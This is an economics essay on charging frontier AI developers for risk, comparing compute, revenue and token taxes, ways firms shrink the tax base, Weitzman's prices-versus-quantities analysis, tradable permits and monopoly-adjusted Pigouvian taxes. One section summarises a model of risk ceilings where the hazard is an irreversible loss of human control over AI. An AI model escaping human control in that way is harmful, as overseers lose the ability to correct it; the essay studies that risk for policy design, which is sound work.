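The exemption for businesses is based on a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Suppose a law firm can draft a contract with $60 of AI or $70 of a paralegal's time. A 20% tax on the AI raises its cost to $72, so the firm uses the paralegal. The contract now costs $10 more to produce, and the government collects nothing. If the government had taxed the finished contract instead, the firm would have kept using AI and the tax would have raised money.

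Diamond and Mirrlees proved this in general. People's welfare depends on the prices they face for the things they buy and the work they sell. If the government can tax each of those as it chooses, it can produce any set of consumer prices without changing the prices that businesses pay one another. A tax on inputs then only adds waste, and the government could make everyone better off by removing that waste. The proof assumes that there are no untaxed pure profits and that the government has every tax it needs, so the result is a guide more than a law.

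The argument against taxing inputs also assumes that production does no harm to outsiders. Suppose a contract costs the firm $60 to draft with AI and $70 with a paralegal, but using AI does $15 of harm to other people. The true cost of using AI is then $75, and a $15 tax on it leads the firm to choose the paralegal, as it should. If the harm is only $5, the true cost is $65, and a $5 tax leaves the firm using AI, which is still the better choice. The original 20% tax, which adds $12, would wrongly push the firm to the paralegal. So a safety externality justifies taxing an input when using that input causes the harm, but the tax should be no larger than the harm.

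A corrective tax should also apply to businesses, because an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server does the same damage whether a household or a bank is running it. Exempting businesses makes sense for raising revenue, but it would exclude much of the activity that a safety charge is meant to price, including all of the developers' own research. Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that they analyse taxes as a way to raise revenue, and they leave aside social harms and existential risk. Their argument is a good reason not to fund pensions with a compute tax, but it doesn't apply to a compute charge meant to price risk.

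Another exception comes from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. When redistributing income is costly, a government may do better to discourage technology that replaces workers, even if this somewhat reduces production. This works only while labour still has substantial value. It is also unrelated to safety and would call for a different rate.

### A unit of compute does not stay the same

A charge on compute reflects a model's danger only as long as compute remains a good measure of that danger. It becomes a worse measure as developers find ways to get more capability out of each FLOP. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later. At a fixed rate per FLOP, the charge for that level of capability would fall from $100 million to $3.7 million, and the government would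 have to triple the rate every year to keep the charge constant.

The drift is too uneven to correct with a fixed annual increase. OpenAI's GPT-5 was likely the first GPT model to use less training compute than the one before it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the training that follows a model's initial run through a mass of text, and applied it to a smaller model. If GPT-5 had followed the earlier trend, its initial run would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Under a charge per FLOP, OpenAI would have paid less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

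The charge would itself speed up the drift. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose access to advanced chips was limited by US export controls. It found more efficient designs, including one that uses only part of the model for each token, and matched the performance of frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Bornstein and Bedi want charges or tradable permits to encourage more of this, because their concerns are emissions and access for smaller companies. The same response is a problem if the charge is meant to price dangerous capabilities, because a developer that finds a way to build the same dangerous model with a tenth of the compute would cut its emissions and its tax bill without reducing the danger.

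### Four ways to shrink the base

Developers can also reduce a measured quantity by rearranging their work.

**Splitting runs.** Suppose the charge is $10 million per 10²⁵ FLOP and applies only to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer planning a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would owe $180 million. It could instead train a model with half that compute, call it finished, and continue training it as a new project. Each run would be below the cutoff, so the developer would owe nothing. Faivre and Cen call size thresholds brittle for this reason. The government can count all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors, or charge from the first FLOP and give each company a single annual allowance.

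**Moving work from training to use.** A developer can often train a model less and have it work longer on each answer, which shifts compute from training to inference (running the model to answer requests). If only training is charged, this saves money without making the model less capable. Inference already uses a lot of compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At the 2.5 billion queries a day that they attribute to OpenAI, this comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, compared with their estimate of close to 10²⁷ for training a state-of-the-art model. Some inference also contributes to training, since a developer can have one model write the text from which the next one learns. A charge on all compute removes the incentive to relabel training as inference,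 but it also falls on ordinary customer use.

**Bundling.** A software company might sell an office suite for $30 a month, of which $20 is really for the AI assistant inside it. If AI revenue is taxed at 10%, the company can declare that the assistant accounts for only $2 and cut the tax from $2 to 20 cents. A fixed charge per token removes the reason to declare a low price, but the tax office then has to count tokens that never appear on an invoice. Faivre and Cen suggest that if a company advertises a product as AI, all of the company's data-centre activity could count as AI activity. That would discourage exaggerated advertising, though a company with a large non-AI business might stop calling its products AI.

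**Selling to an affiliate.** A developer can sell $100 of model access to its own subsidiary for $10, and the subsidiary can sell it to customers for the full $100. A 10% tax on the developer's revenue then raises $1 instead of $10. The simplest remedy is to ignore sales within a corporate group and tax the first sale to an outsider. Another is to replace the reported figure with a standard one. Irwin and colleagues suggest this for tokens, borrowing from Norway's norm taxes. When auditors cannot trust a developer's count, the developer would pay for the average number of tokens that its type of model uses. Nobody has yet worked out reliable averages, and a developer whose real use is above average would pay less than it would on its true count.

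Users of open-weight models can avoid a sales-based charge altogether. Developers publish these models' parameters, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines without buying anything. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem and propose research on an international register of advanced chips. Large companies can also avoid a tax on cloud computing. Faivre and Cen point out that taxing purchases of data-centre compute encourages these companies to build their own centres. The government can tax internal use too, but it must then charge per unit of compute, because a company that uses its own machines pays no price to tax.

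### Charging the higher of two bases

A government can make most of these manoeuvres less profitable by calculating the charge in two ways and collecting the larger amount. If $K$ is the value of the compute a company uses, $R$ is its AI revenue, and $a$ and $b$ are the two rates, the company owes

$$T = \max(aK,\; bR).$$

Suppose a developer owes either 1% of its AI revenue or 1.5% of the market rental value of the compute it uses, whichever is larger. With $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of compute, it owes $100 million, because the compute charge would be only $90 million. If it hides $4 billion of revenue in bundles, the revenue charge falls to $60 million, but it still owes $90 million on its compute. Hiding the revenue therefore saves it $10 million, compared with $40 million under a charge on revenue alone. Hiding only compute would save nothing. To owe less than $90 million,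 the developer has to understate both revenue and compute, and its cloud suppliers keep records of the compute.

A company should not be able to shrink both bases with the same move. Compute and revenue make a good pair, because bundling AI with other products can hide revenue but doesn't change how many chips a company needs. Training compute and tokens sold also work fairly well together, since a developer that shifts work from training to use will usually generate more tokens. Chips owned and training compute are a poor pair, because a company can avoid both by renting machines abroad. H.R. 10044, a bill in the US House of Representatives, also has two bases.

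However, only the larger charge affects the company's next decision. The developer above could use another $667 million of compute before its bill rose. That matters little if the charge pays for an oversight office, but a corrective tax is meant to price every additional unit of the taxed activity. Adding the two charges would price both activities, but the developer would again save $40 million by hiding its $4 billion. The higher-of-two rule therefore suits a charge meant to raise money better than one meant to correct harm.

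### Where the charge applies

Combining two bases for a charge doesn't help if a company can move both to another country. A government can charge for AI where companies produce it or where customers use it, and relocation affects these two charges very differently.

An electricity tax is one way to charge at the place of production. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a proposal to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and object that it would penalise centres that run on clean energy and encourage companies to move. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $46 million annually, which would give its owner a good reason to build the next one elsewhere. But the tax would hardly affect what OpenAI does with its models. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering 2.5 billion queries a day takes about 850,000 kilowatt-hours. The tax on that would be about $16 million a year,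 which is less than OpenAI's revenue for a single day. The estimate leaves out training and assumes short answers, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

Some evidence suggests that taxes affect where technology companies go. Irwin and colleagues cite research finding that innovative firms tended to move to countries with lower tax rates, and that higher personal and corporate taxes reduced patenting. That research concerns income taxes and the location of firms and inventors. Developers can probably move training more easily than researchers, because a training run needs chips and power but no customers nearby.

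A tax on domestic data centres is also poorly targeted, because it applies to a foreign company that rents machines in the country and misses a domestic developer that rents them abroad. The government could require the domestic developer to pay the tax on compute it imports, as many VAT systems do for services that businesses buy from other countries. The developer might respond by having a foreign subsidiary buy the compute, so the rule would need to cover the whole corporate group.

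A government can instead charge for AI where customers use it. Irwin and colleagues consider this one of the main advantages of a token tax, because a country with no AI developers would collect money whenever people there used AI, wherever the servers were. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the US already tax digital services this way, with the seller collecting the tax at checkout. A multinational buyer could still avoid the tax by routing its purchases through an office in an untaxed country, but most households could not.

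Use is the wrong thing to charge for if the danger arises in training or in a developer's internal research. A government can combine the two approaches by charging for the compute behind a model, wherever the training took place, in proportion to the developer's sales in the country. Suppose a developer used $2 billion of compute to create a model and makes 15% of its sales in Britain. A British charge of 5% would apply to $300 million of that compute and raise $15 million. Moving the data centre would not change the bill. The developer could avoid the charge only by giving up its British customers or understating the compute it used abroad, which British officials could not easily check without help from other governments.

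That need for help is behind the most prominent recent proposal for an international charge. In August 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, published *Taxing times*, a paper on tax reform by the Oxford political economist Ben Ansell. The paper lists an AI token tax among measures for a future of concentrated wealth and possible mass unemployment. The tax would capture part of the value that AI models create, but it would require consistent auditing of AI companies and so would probably depend on international cooperation. A separate tax on unearned returns to AI capital is meant for the extreme case in which a few people own most AI wealth.

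IPPR's *Nearly four-fifths of Britain’s rising fiscal costs will come from ageing* (2026), the press release for the paper, suggests exploring the international token tax but gives no rate or rules for dividing the revenue. Because the tax is meant for redistribution, it could reasonably exempt business use in the way Korinek and Lockwood recommend. The tax would do little about the risks of training a frontier model.

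A token tax may need less international cooperation than Ansell suggests. Britain could use its existing VAT system to collect a percentage of what its residents pay for AI, without an agreement to audit anyone's servers. It would need other countries' help if it charged a fixed sum per token or tried to tax compute used abroad.

Diplomatic conflict is harder to avoid. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, which fell largely on American companies, the US threatened retaliatory tariffs against any country that refused to withdraw the taxes, according to Irwin and colleagues. The National (2026) also mentions political obstacles in Washington to Ansell's token tax. Irwin and colleagues recommend that a group of countries act together, citing the EU's success in passing its data protection and AI laws despite American opposition. A large bloc has more bargaining power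 than Britain alone, and a developer would lose much more revenue by giving up the bloc's customers.

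## Choosing between a price, a limit and a mixture

A regulator that has chosen what to measure can charge developers for each unit or limit how many units they may have. If it knows their costs, the two work equally well. For example, if a charge of $10 million per unit would lead a developer to remove 30 units of risk, the regulator can get the same result by ordering it to remove 30. (The figures in this section's examples are illustrative.) The choice matters when the regulator has to commit before it knows the costs. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard comparison of the two in that situation.

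Economists tend to prefer prices, partly because setting one price seems to take less information than giving every company a separate order. Weitzman rejected that reason because finding the right price takes the same information as finding the right quantity. He also pointed out that companies almost never use prices to control their own divisions. Ford and General Motors tried this on a small scale and gave it up.

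### When the regulator has to guess the cost

Let $q$ be the number of units of risk that a developer removes from a model. Suppose removing one more unit is worth $100 - bq$ to the public and costs the developer $z + cq$. The developer knows $z$, but the regulator knows only that it has a mean of zero and a variance of $s^2$. As $q$ increases, the benefit of removing another unit falls at rate $b$ and the cost rises at rate $c$.

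If the regulator limits the remaining risk, it should require the developer to remove $\hat q = 100/(b+c)$ units, the amount at which the benefit of removing one more unit equals its expected cost. The developer then removes $\hat q$ units whatever $z$ turns out to be. If the regulator uses a price, it should charge $p = c\hat q$ for each unit of risk that remains. The developer removes risk until $z + cq = p$, which gives $q = \hat q - z/c$. On average this is the same amount as under the limit, but the developer removes less when safety is expensive and more when it is cheap.

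At $\hat q$, one more unit has a net benefit of $-z$, and the net benefit falls at a rate of $b + c$ from there. Moving from $\hat q$ to $\hat q - z/c$ therefore changes the total by

$$(-z)\left(-\frac{z}{c}\right) - \frac{b+c}{2}\left(\frac{z}{c}\right)^2 = \frac{z^2(c-b)}{2c^2}.$$

The average of $z^2$ is $s^2$, so the expected advantage of the price over the limit is

$$\Delta = \frac{s^2(c-b)}{2c^2}.$$

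The price is better if $c$ is larger than $b$, and the limit is better if $b$ is larger. Suppose $c = 2$ and $z$ is +20 or −20 with equal odds, so $s^2 = 400$. The loss in this table is how much less net benefit the public gets than it would from the best quantity for that cost.

| Slope of benefit | Cost | Best quantity | Quantity under the limit | Loss | Quantity under the price | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
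| $b = 1$ | High | 26.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| $b = 1$ | Low | 40.0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| $b = 4$ | High | 13.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 133.3 |
| $b = 4$ | Low | 20.0 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 133.3 |

The price does better than the limit by 50 when $b = 1$ and worse by 100 when $b = 4$. The developer responds too little to its costs under the limit and too much under the price.

Wrongly choosing a price can do much more harm than wrongly choosing a limit. With $b = 1$, the price is better by at most 50, whatever $c$ is. But the limit is better by 400 when $c$ is 0.5, and its advantage keeps growing as $c$ approaches zero. When each unit of safety costs about the same as the last, a small error in the price makes the developer do far too much or far too little. Weitzman concluded that planners would often prefer a quantity because it avoids very bad mistakes. If costs rise very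 steeply, the two rules give almost the same result.

The formula assumes that the marginal curves are straight lines and that $z$ moves the whole cost curve up or down. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* (Watson and Ridker, 1984) drops both assumptions, using errors that multiply costs and curved functions based on data. Errors about AI safety could easily multiply costs too, for example if every test takes twice as long as the regulator expected. The slope $c$ is then also uncertain, and Weitzman shows that more uncertainty about how strongly a company responds to a price favours the limit.

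### Steady harm and danger points

For AI, $b$ depends on whether each unit of risk does about as much harm as the one before. If a model helps with small frauds, the thousandth fraud probably does about as much harm as the first, so $b$ is close to zero and a price works well.

Other harms jump once a model passes a danger point. A model that can guide an amateur through nine of the ten steps in making a biological weapon may do little harm, while one that can also explain the tenth may do a great deal. Near that point, $b$ is very large. Weitzman's examples include a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution, and a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. An official who offered a price per flight might get too few flights, which would be a disaster.

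This argument for a limit depends on knowing roughly where the danger point is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50 units of remaining risk, and passing it would do 4,000 of harm. Each extra unit in that range adds a 1 in 40 chance of disaster, or 100 of expected harm. Expected harm therefore rises at a constant rate, so $b$ is zero and the formula favours a price. Tests that narrow the range to 28 to 32 units would strengthen the case for a limit. A regulator that cares more about the worst case than about the average might want a limit anyway.

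The choice can also depend on what is easy to measure. Weitzman notes that a price is at a disadvantage when a pass-or-fail test is easy but measuring the exact amount is hard. This is often true for AI evaluators, who can test whether a model completes a dangerous task more easily than they can measure how much risk it poses.

### Uncertainty about the benefits

Suppose the regulator is also unsure how much good safety does, so that the benefit of one more unit is $100 + v - bq$, where $v$ has a mean of zero. The developer ignores $v$ under either rule, because it responds only to its own costs and the regulator's price or order. Both rules miss the best quantity more often, but the extra loss is the same on average for each if $v$ and $z$ are unrelated. *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (Adar and Griffin, 1976) likewise found that taxes, standards and auctioned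 rights are equally good in expectation when only the damage is uncertain.

Uncertainty about the slope $b$ is just as easy to handle, because the formula uses the average slope. If $b$ is equally likely to be 1 or 4, the average is 2.5 and the limit is better by 25.

The ranking can change if the benefits and costs of safety rise and fall together, because a price then makes the developer cut back on safety when it is worth most. The price's advantage falls by the covariance between benefits and costs, divided by $c$. In the example with $b = 1$, suppose the benefit of safety is 5 higher when the cost is 20 higher, and 5 lower when the cost is 20 lower. The covariance is then 100, which eliminates the price's advantage of 50.

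Safety work on AI could well cost the most when it is most valuable, since a model with unfamiliar abilities may be both harder to make safe and more dangerous. But the worst flaws may instead be the cheapest to fix, in which case a price leads the developer to do more safety work when it does the most good.

### Several developers

A price looks better when there are several developers with different costs, because the cheapest ones do more of the work. For $n$ similar developers whose costs have a correlation of $r$, Weitzman's formula becomes

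$$\Delta_n = \frac{s^2}{2c} - \frac{bs^2}{2c^2}\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

With $b = 4$ and $c = 2$, the limit beats the price by 100 with one developer. With four developers whose costs vary independently, the price beats separate limits by 50. If the correlation between their costs is above one third, separate limits do better again. Weitzman expected this correlation to be high when companies use similar technology, as frontier developers do, so the case for a price is probably weaker for them than for four unrelated companies.

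Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when several jurisdictions regulate, each should still compare the slopes of its own benefits and costs, provided their uncertainties are independent.

### Trading the limits

A regulator can limit total risk while leaving most of the reduction to the developers with the lowest safety costs. It issues permits for the risk it allows and lets developers trade them. A developer with low safety costs removes more risk and sells its spare permits to one with high costs. In the example with four independent developers, trading is worth 75 more than separate limits and 25 more than a price.

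Trading permits works only if a unit of risk at one company can replace a unit at another. Suppose the danger point is 10 units per model, and two developers each hold permits for 9. If one sells 2 permits to the other, the total is still 18, but the buyer's model can now reach 11. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If the benefits are independent, tradable limits are never the best choice. Tradable permits are therefore better suited to harms that add up across the industry than to a catastrophe that one model could cause.

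Permits also require the regulator to observe what it limits. Montero (2004), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, studies a regulator that can see each firm's clean-up technology but not its output or emissions. In some cases, ordinary standards then produce lower emissions than permits. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it gave a developer credit for installing a safety filter but could not see that the developer had greatly expanded use of the model.

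In a market with few traders, a seller can also raise the price by selling fewer permits. Suppose one developer is the only seller and can free up each permit by doing $20 million of safety work. Its rivals would pay $100 million for the first permit and $1 million less for each one after that. In a competitive market they would buy 80 at $20 million each. The lone seller earns more by selling 40 at $60 million each. Instead of buying the other 40, the rivals do safety work themselves at a higher cost than the seller's, and a quarter of the gains from trade are lost.

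A large buyer can do the reverse and buy too few permits to keep the price down. A developer could also hoard permits to keep them from a rival. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that with only two traders, some worthwhile sales will fail even if neither trader is dominant. The limit on total risk still holds in all these cases, but meeting it costs more than necessary.

### Allowances for AI computing

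Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable allowances for the electrical power that companies use to run models for customers. They exempt training, because they think a cap on it would be unrealistic and would harm research. The government would give the allowances away, since the companies might relocate if they had to buy them. Each company receives

$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i,$$

where $O_i$ is its output in FLOP, $B$ is a benchmark for power per FLOP and $C_i$ is an adjustment that rewards or penalises it. A company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark has a fifth of its allowances left to sell, if its adjustment is 1. It can also save them for later years. A company that uses more than it holds pays a heavy penalty.

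This cap-and-trade scheme might not cap total computing use, because a company that just meets the benchmark gets enough allowances for all its current output, and more if its output grows. The scheme is closer to an energy-efficiency standard. Bornstein and Bedi also describe grandfathering, which gives each company a shrinking fraction of its past use. That would limit the total more firmly, but it would favour companies that used a lot in the past.

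They prove that companies would use less compute under their scheme. In their model, a company that uses $x$ FLOP suffers a performance loss of $x^{-k}$ and pays $a$ per FLOP. Without allowances, it chooses $x = (k/a)^{1/(k+1)}$. If an allowance for one FLOP sells for $m$, it chooses

$$x = \left(\frac{k}{a+m}\right)^{1/(k+1)}.$$

With $k = 1$, $a = 1$ and $m = 3$, the company's compute use falls by half. However, the formula does not include the number of allowances the company receives, so the proof is really about a price per FLOP. The proof also treats the price $m$ as fixed, although Bornstein and Bedi call the industry an oligopoly, and a large company could influence that price.

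Letting developers save allowances is another weakness if the aim is safety, because a developer could save them for several years and use them all on one dangerous deployment. Weitzman's *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* also gives an economic reason for doubt. In his model, firms learn about future costs two periods before the regulator does, and either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always performs better than letting firms move permits between periods.

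### A ceiling and a floor on the permit price

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed permits whose price has a ceiling and a floor. A company can exceed its permits by paying a fixed penalty per unit, so it will never pay more than that for a permit. It can also collect a smaller fixed subsidy for each permit it leaves unused, so it will never sell one for less.

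In the example with $b = 4$, the regulator could issue permits that require the developer to remove 16.7 units, with a price ceiling of 46.7 (the penalty) and a price floor of 20 (the subsidy). If costs are high, the developer removes 13.3 units and pays the penalty on the shortfall. If costs are low, it removes 20 units and collects the subsidy on its unused permits. These are the best quantities in the table for each case, so the loss is zero in both.

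The match is perfect only because there are two possible costs. With more than two, a well-set mixture still does at least as well as the better of the two simple rules, because the regulator can turn it into either one. Setting the ceiling equal to the floor makes it a plain price, and setting the floor at zero with a ceiling too high to matter makes it a plain limit.

The ceiling also restrains a dominant seller. If the government in the earlier example offers extra permits at $40 million, the lone seller can no longer charge $60 million. The seller then does best by selling 60 permits at $40 million, and the government does not have to issue any extra permits.

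Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, note that regulators rarely use the more elaborate schemes economists have designed. In the simpler schemes they study, the price rises with the amount of pollution. The price should rise faster when the regulator is less sure of costs across the industry, and more slowly when firms differ in ways the regulator can see. A steep schedule leaves firms with different marginal costs, so the firms that can cut pollution most cheaply cut too little.

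### A tax below a hard limit

A price ceiling is dangerous if harm rises sharply beyond a known point, because the ceiling lets a developer pay to exceed that point. A better mixture then is a tax on the remaining risk together with a limit that nobody may exceed, even by paying.

Suppose a model starts with 100 units of risk. Each remaining unit does $10 million of harm, but leaving more than 40 could cause a catastrophe. Removing the $q$-th unit costs one developer $q/8$ million dollars and another $q/5$ million.

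- With a tax of $10 million per unit and no limit, the first developer leaves 20 units and the second leaves 50, which is past the danger point.
- With a limit of 40 and no tax, both leave 40. The first developer stops even though it could remove 20 more units for less than the $10 million of harm that each one does.
- With both, the first leaves 20 and the second leaves 40.

The limit has to be a real prohibition, because if the only penalty for exceeding it is a fixed fine, the fine is just a higher price. When the developer learns faster than the regulator, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo also recommend a hard limit, with a fixed fee instead of the per-unit tax.

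### A risk ceiling and a development deadline

A hard limit on risk can also be impossible to meet in time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator that wants to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard, which is the rate at which an irreversible loss of human control over AI occurs if it has not happened yet. The deadline caps how many months late any capability milestone may arrive, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The regulator has to commit before it knows how productive safety research is.

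In the model, a developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge $S$, which multiplies the hazard of every later model by $e^{-S}$. In the main scenario, half of the hazard comes from operating a model and half from moving to a stronger one.

The numbers are mostly judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regime in which outside assessors limit each company's risk cuts the chance to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and scales the productivity of safety research, $a$, so that $a = 1$ produces the 40% figure. He assumes that compute doubles every six months. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies,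 and the deadline allows 12 months of delay.

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The developer therefore needs $S \geq \ln 57 \approx 4.05$, enough to halve the hazard almost six times. Even with all its compute in safety research, it gains at most $0.236a$ of knowledge a month, and it has 18 + 12 = 30 months. Both promises can hold only if

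$$0.236a \times 30 \geq 4.05, \quad \text{or} \quad a \geq 0.57.$$

If the regulator can't rule out a lower productivity, no rule can guarantee both.

Gan also finds a policy that works when $a$ is at least 0.69. The developer spends 12 months on safety research alone, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At $a = 0.69$, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below 1, another version of the policy would reduce that loss to 4.1%. For values of $a$ between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan leaves open whether any policy works.

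If the regulator keeps only the ceiling, unproductive safety research leads to long delays. Gan's version of the ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The ceiling can also increase the total danger, because developers operate risky models for longer. At half productivity, it raises the chance of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points if Gan adjusts the hazards to keep the full-speed risk at 75%. If he leaves the hazards unchanged, the full-speed risk is 93.5% and the ceiling lowers it by 5.4 points. Rules that fix how developers divide their compute keep development on schedule but let the risk vary.

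The 75% figure is much higher than many other estimates. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower figure would not change the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. The thresholds depend more on the assumption that old safety knowledge protects new models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the 12-month policy needs a productivity of 1.07, which is more than the scenario assumes. A slower, 36-month path lowers the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.59 but raises the cost to customers from 13% to 43%.

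Gan also assumes that the developer obeys the rule, that compute grows at the same rate regardless and that assessors can measure the hazard. The rival appears only as a fixed deadline, so the model leaves out racing incentives. These assumptions make the promises easier to keep than they would be in practice, so the evidence that a pair of promises can fail (0.57) is stronger than the evidence that a pair can succeed (0.69).

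A regulator that promises both a risk ceiling and a deadline has set two limits, and neither adjusts when safety turns out to be expensive. Roberts and Spence's price ceiling sets in advance what happens if a permit limit proves too costly. The regulator needs a similar clause stating which limit it will relax and by how much.

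## Setting a deployment tax when demand and market power are unknown

A deployment tax is a charge on each unit of AI that customers use. In a competitive market, the right rate is the harm that one more unit does to other people, as Pigou proposed. That rate can be much too high for a developer with market power, which can charge well above its costs without losing most of its customers. Such a developer already holds sales down, because selling more would mean cutting the price for everyone. James Buchanan argued in 1969 that taxing such a firm for the full harm can do more damage than not taxing it at all. *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly* (Barnett, 1980) derives a rate that allows for market power.

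### One seller or three

Suppose customers buy $Q$ units when the price in dollars is $P = 100 - Q$. Each unit costs 20 to supply and causes $e$ of harm to other people. (The figures in this section's examples are illustrative.) Each additional sale benefits the public until the price customers will pay falls to the cost plus the harm, so the best quantity is $Q^* = 80 - e$.

A single seller has to lower its price on every unit to sell one more, so an extra unit adds only $100 - 2Q$ to its revenue. With a tax of $t$ per unit, it sells until $100 - 2Q = 20 + t$, which gives $Q = (80 - t)/2$. This equals the best quantity when

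$$t = 2e - 80.$$

If the harm is 50 per unit, the right tax is 20 per unit. Without a tax, the seller would sell 40 units. The best quantity is 30, and a tax of 50 would cut sales to 15. After subtracting the harm, society gains 450 at the best quantity, 400 with no tax and 337.5 with the tax of 50. If the harm is 30 per unit, the best quantity is 50, more than the seller would choose to sell, so the government should pay a subsidy of 20 per unit.

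According to *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets*, whether a full tax helps depends on how the harm compares with the gap between the seller's price and unit cost. Here that gap is 40 without a tax, and a full tax is better than no tax only if the harm exceeds about 53.

Now suppose $n$ equal sellers each choose how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. One more unit adds $100 - Q - Q/n$ to a seller's revenue, and the right tax becomes

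$$t = e - \frac{80 - e}{n}.$$

| Harm per unit | Right tax, one seller | Right tax, three sellers | Right tax, very many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −20 (a subsidy) | 13.3 | 30 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 70 | 60 | 66.7 | 70 |

A regulator can easily impose a tax when it should offer a subsidy. Suppose the harm is 30 per unit and the regulator sees three competing developers, but their customers would never switch, so each developer acts like a single seller. The regulator sets a tax of 13.3 per unit when it should set a subsidy of 20, and sales fall to 33 units instead of rising to 50. Misjudging demand can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the harm is 50 and there is a single seller. If the regulator thinks the keenest customers would pay 100 when they would actually pay 130, it sets a tax of 20 when it should set a subsidy of 10.

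The right tax also depends on how the sellers compete, not just on how many there are. *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition* (Requate, 2005) surveys models in which companies choose prices, quantities or whether to enter the market. If two companies with equal costs sell identical products and compete on price, they undercut each other until the price equals the cost, so the right tax equals the full harm. Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas, in *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*, find that the right tax can exceed the harm when the number of companies is not fixed. One reason is that every entrant pays its own fixed costs, and a high tax discourages this wasteful duplication. They also find that combining a licence fee with a lower tax can work better than a tax alone.

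The discount for market power is smaller if developers can reduce harm without giving up many sales. Suppose the government taxes harmful incidents that each do 50 of harm, and a developer's markup over its cost and tax is 30 per sale. If preventing an incident means giving up one sale, Barnett's rule gives a tax of 50 − 30 = 20. If it means giving up only half a sale on average, the tax is 50 − (0.5 × 30) = 35.

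### Catastrophes and harms unrelated to sales

Market power affects the right tax less as the harm grows. In the table, the number of sellers changes the right tax by up to 50 when the harm is 30, but by only 10 when the harm is 70. At a harm of 80 or more, no sale is worthwhile, and the tax should be high enough to stop all sales.

The formula also assumes that each sale adds to the harm, but a model that could be stolen and misused may be about as dangerous with a thousand customers as with a million. A tax of 50 would cut the single seller's sales from 40 to 15, but the seller would still make a profit of 225, so it would still release the model. Customers would lose most of the service, and the danger would remain. A condition on the release itself would address that danger better. Market power also doesn't justify treating a developer's internal research more leniently, because high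 prices for customers do nothing to limit that research.

High prices are also a crude way to prevent misuse. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* objects that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. A monopolist's markup does too. It turns away the customers who value the service least, and they may not be the ones who cause harm. A fraudster willing to pay 90 will still buy at the single seller's price of 60.

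### Who ends up paying

The developer pays the tax, but its customers usually bear part of it through higher prices. Economists call the price increase per dollar of tax the pass-through. In the example with $n$ sellers it is $n/(n+1)$, so a single seller passes on 50 cents of each dollar and three sellers pass on 75 cents. With a harm of 50, the single seller's tax of 20 raises its price from 60 to 70. Three sellers start at a price of 40, and their tax of 40 also raises it to 70. Customers pay the cost plus the harm in both cases, but the single seller keeps a profit of 900 while the three sellers share 300.

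These fractions depend on demand being a straight line. Suppose instead that a 1% price increase always reduces use by about 2%. A single seller then charges twice its cost, including the tax, so each dollar of tax adds two dollars to the price. A regulator therefore can't work out who will pay just by counting developers.

Large customers may be able to resist a price increase. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Some customers resell AI inside their own products, so the developer and the reseller may each absorb some of the tax or add to it before it reaches consumers.

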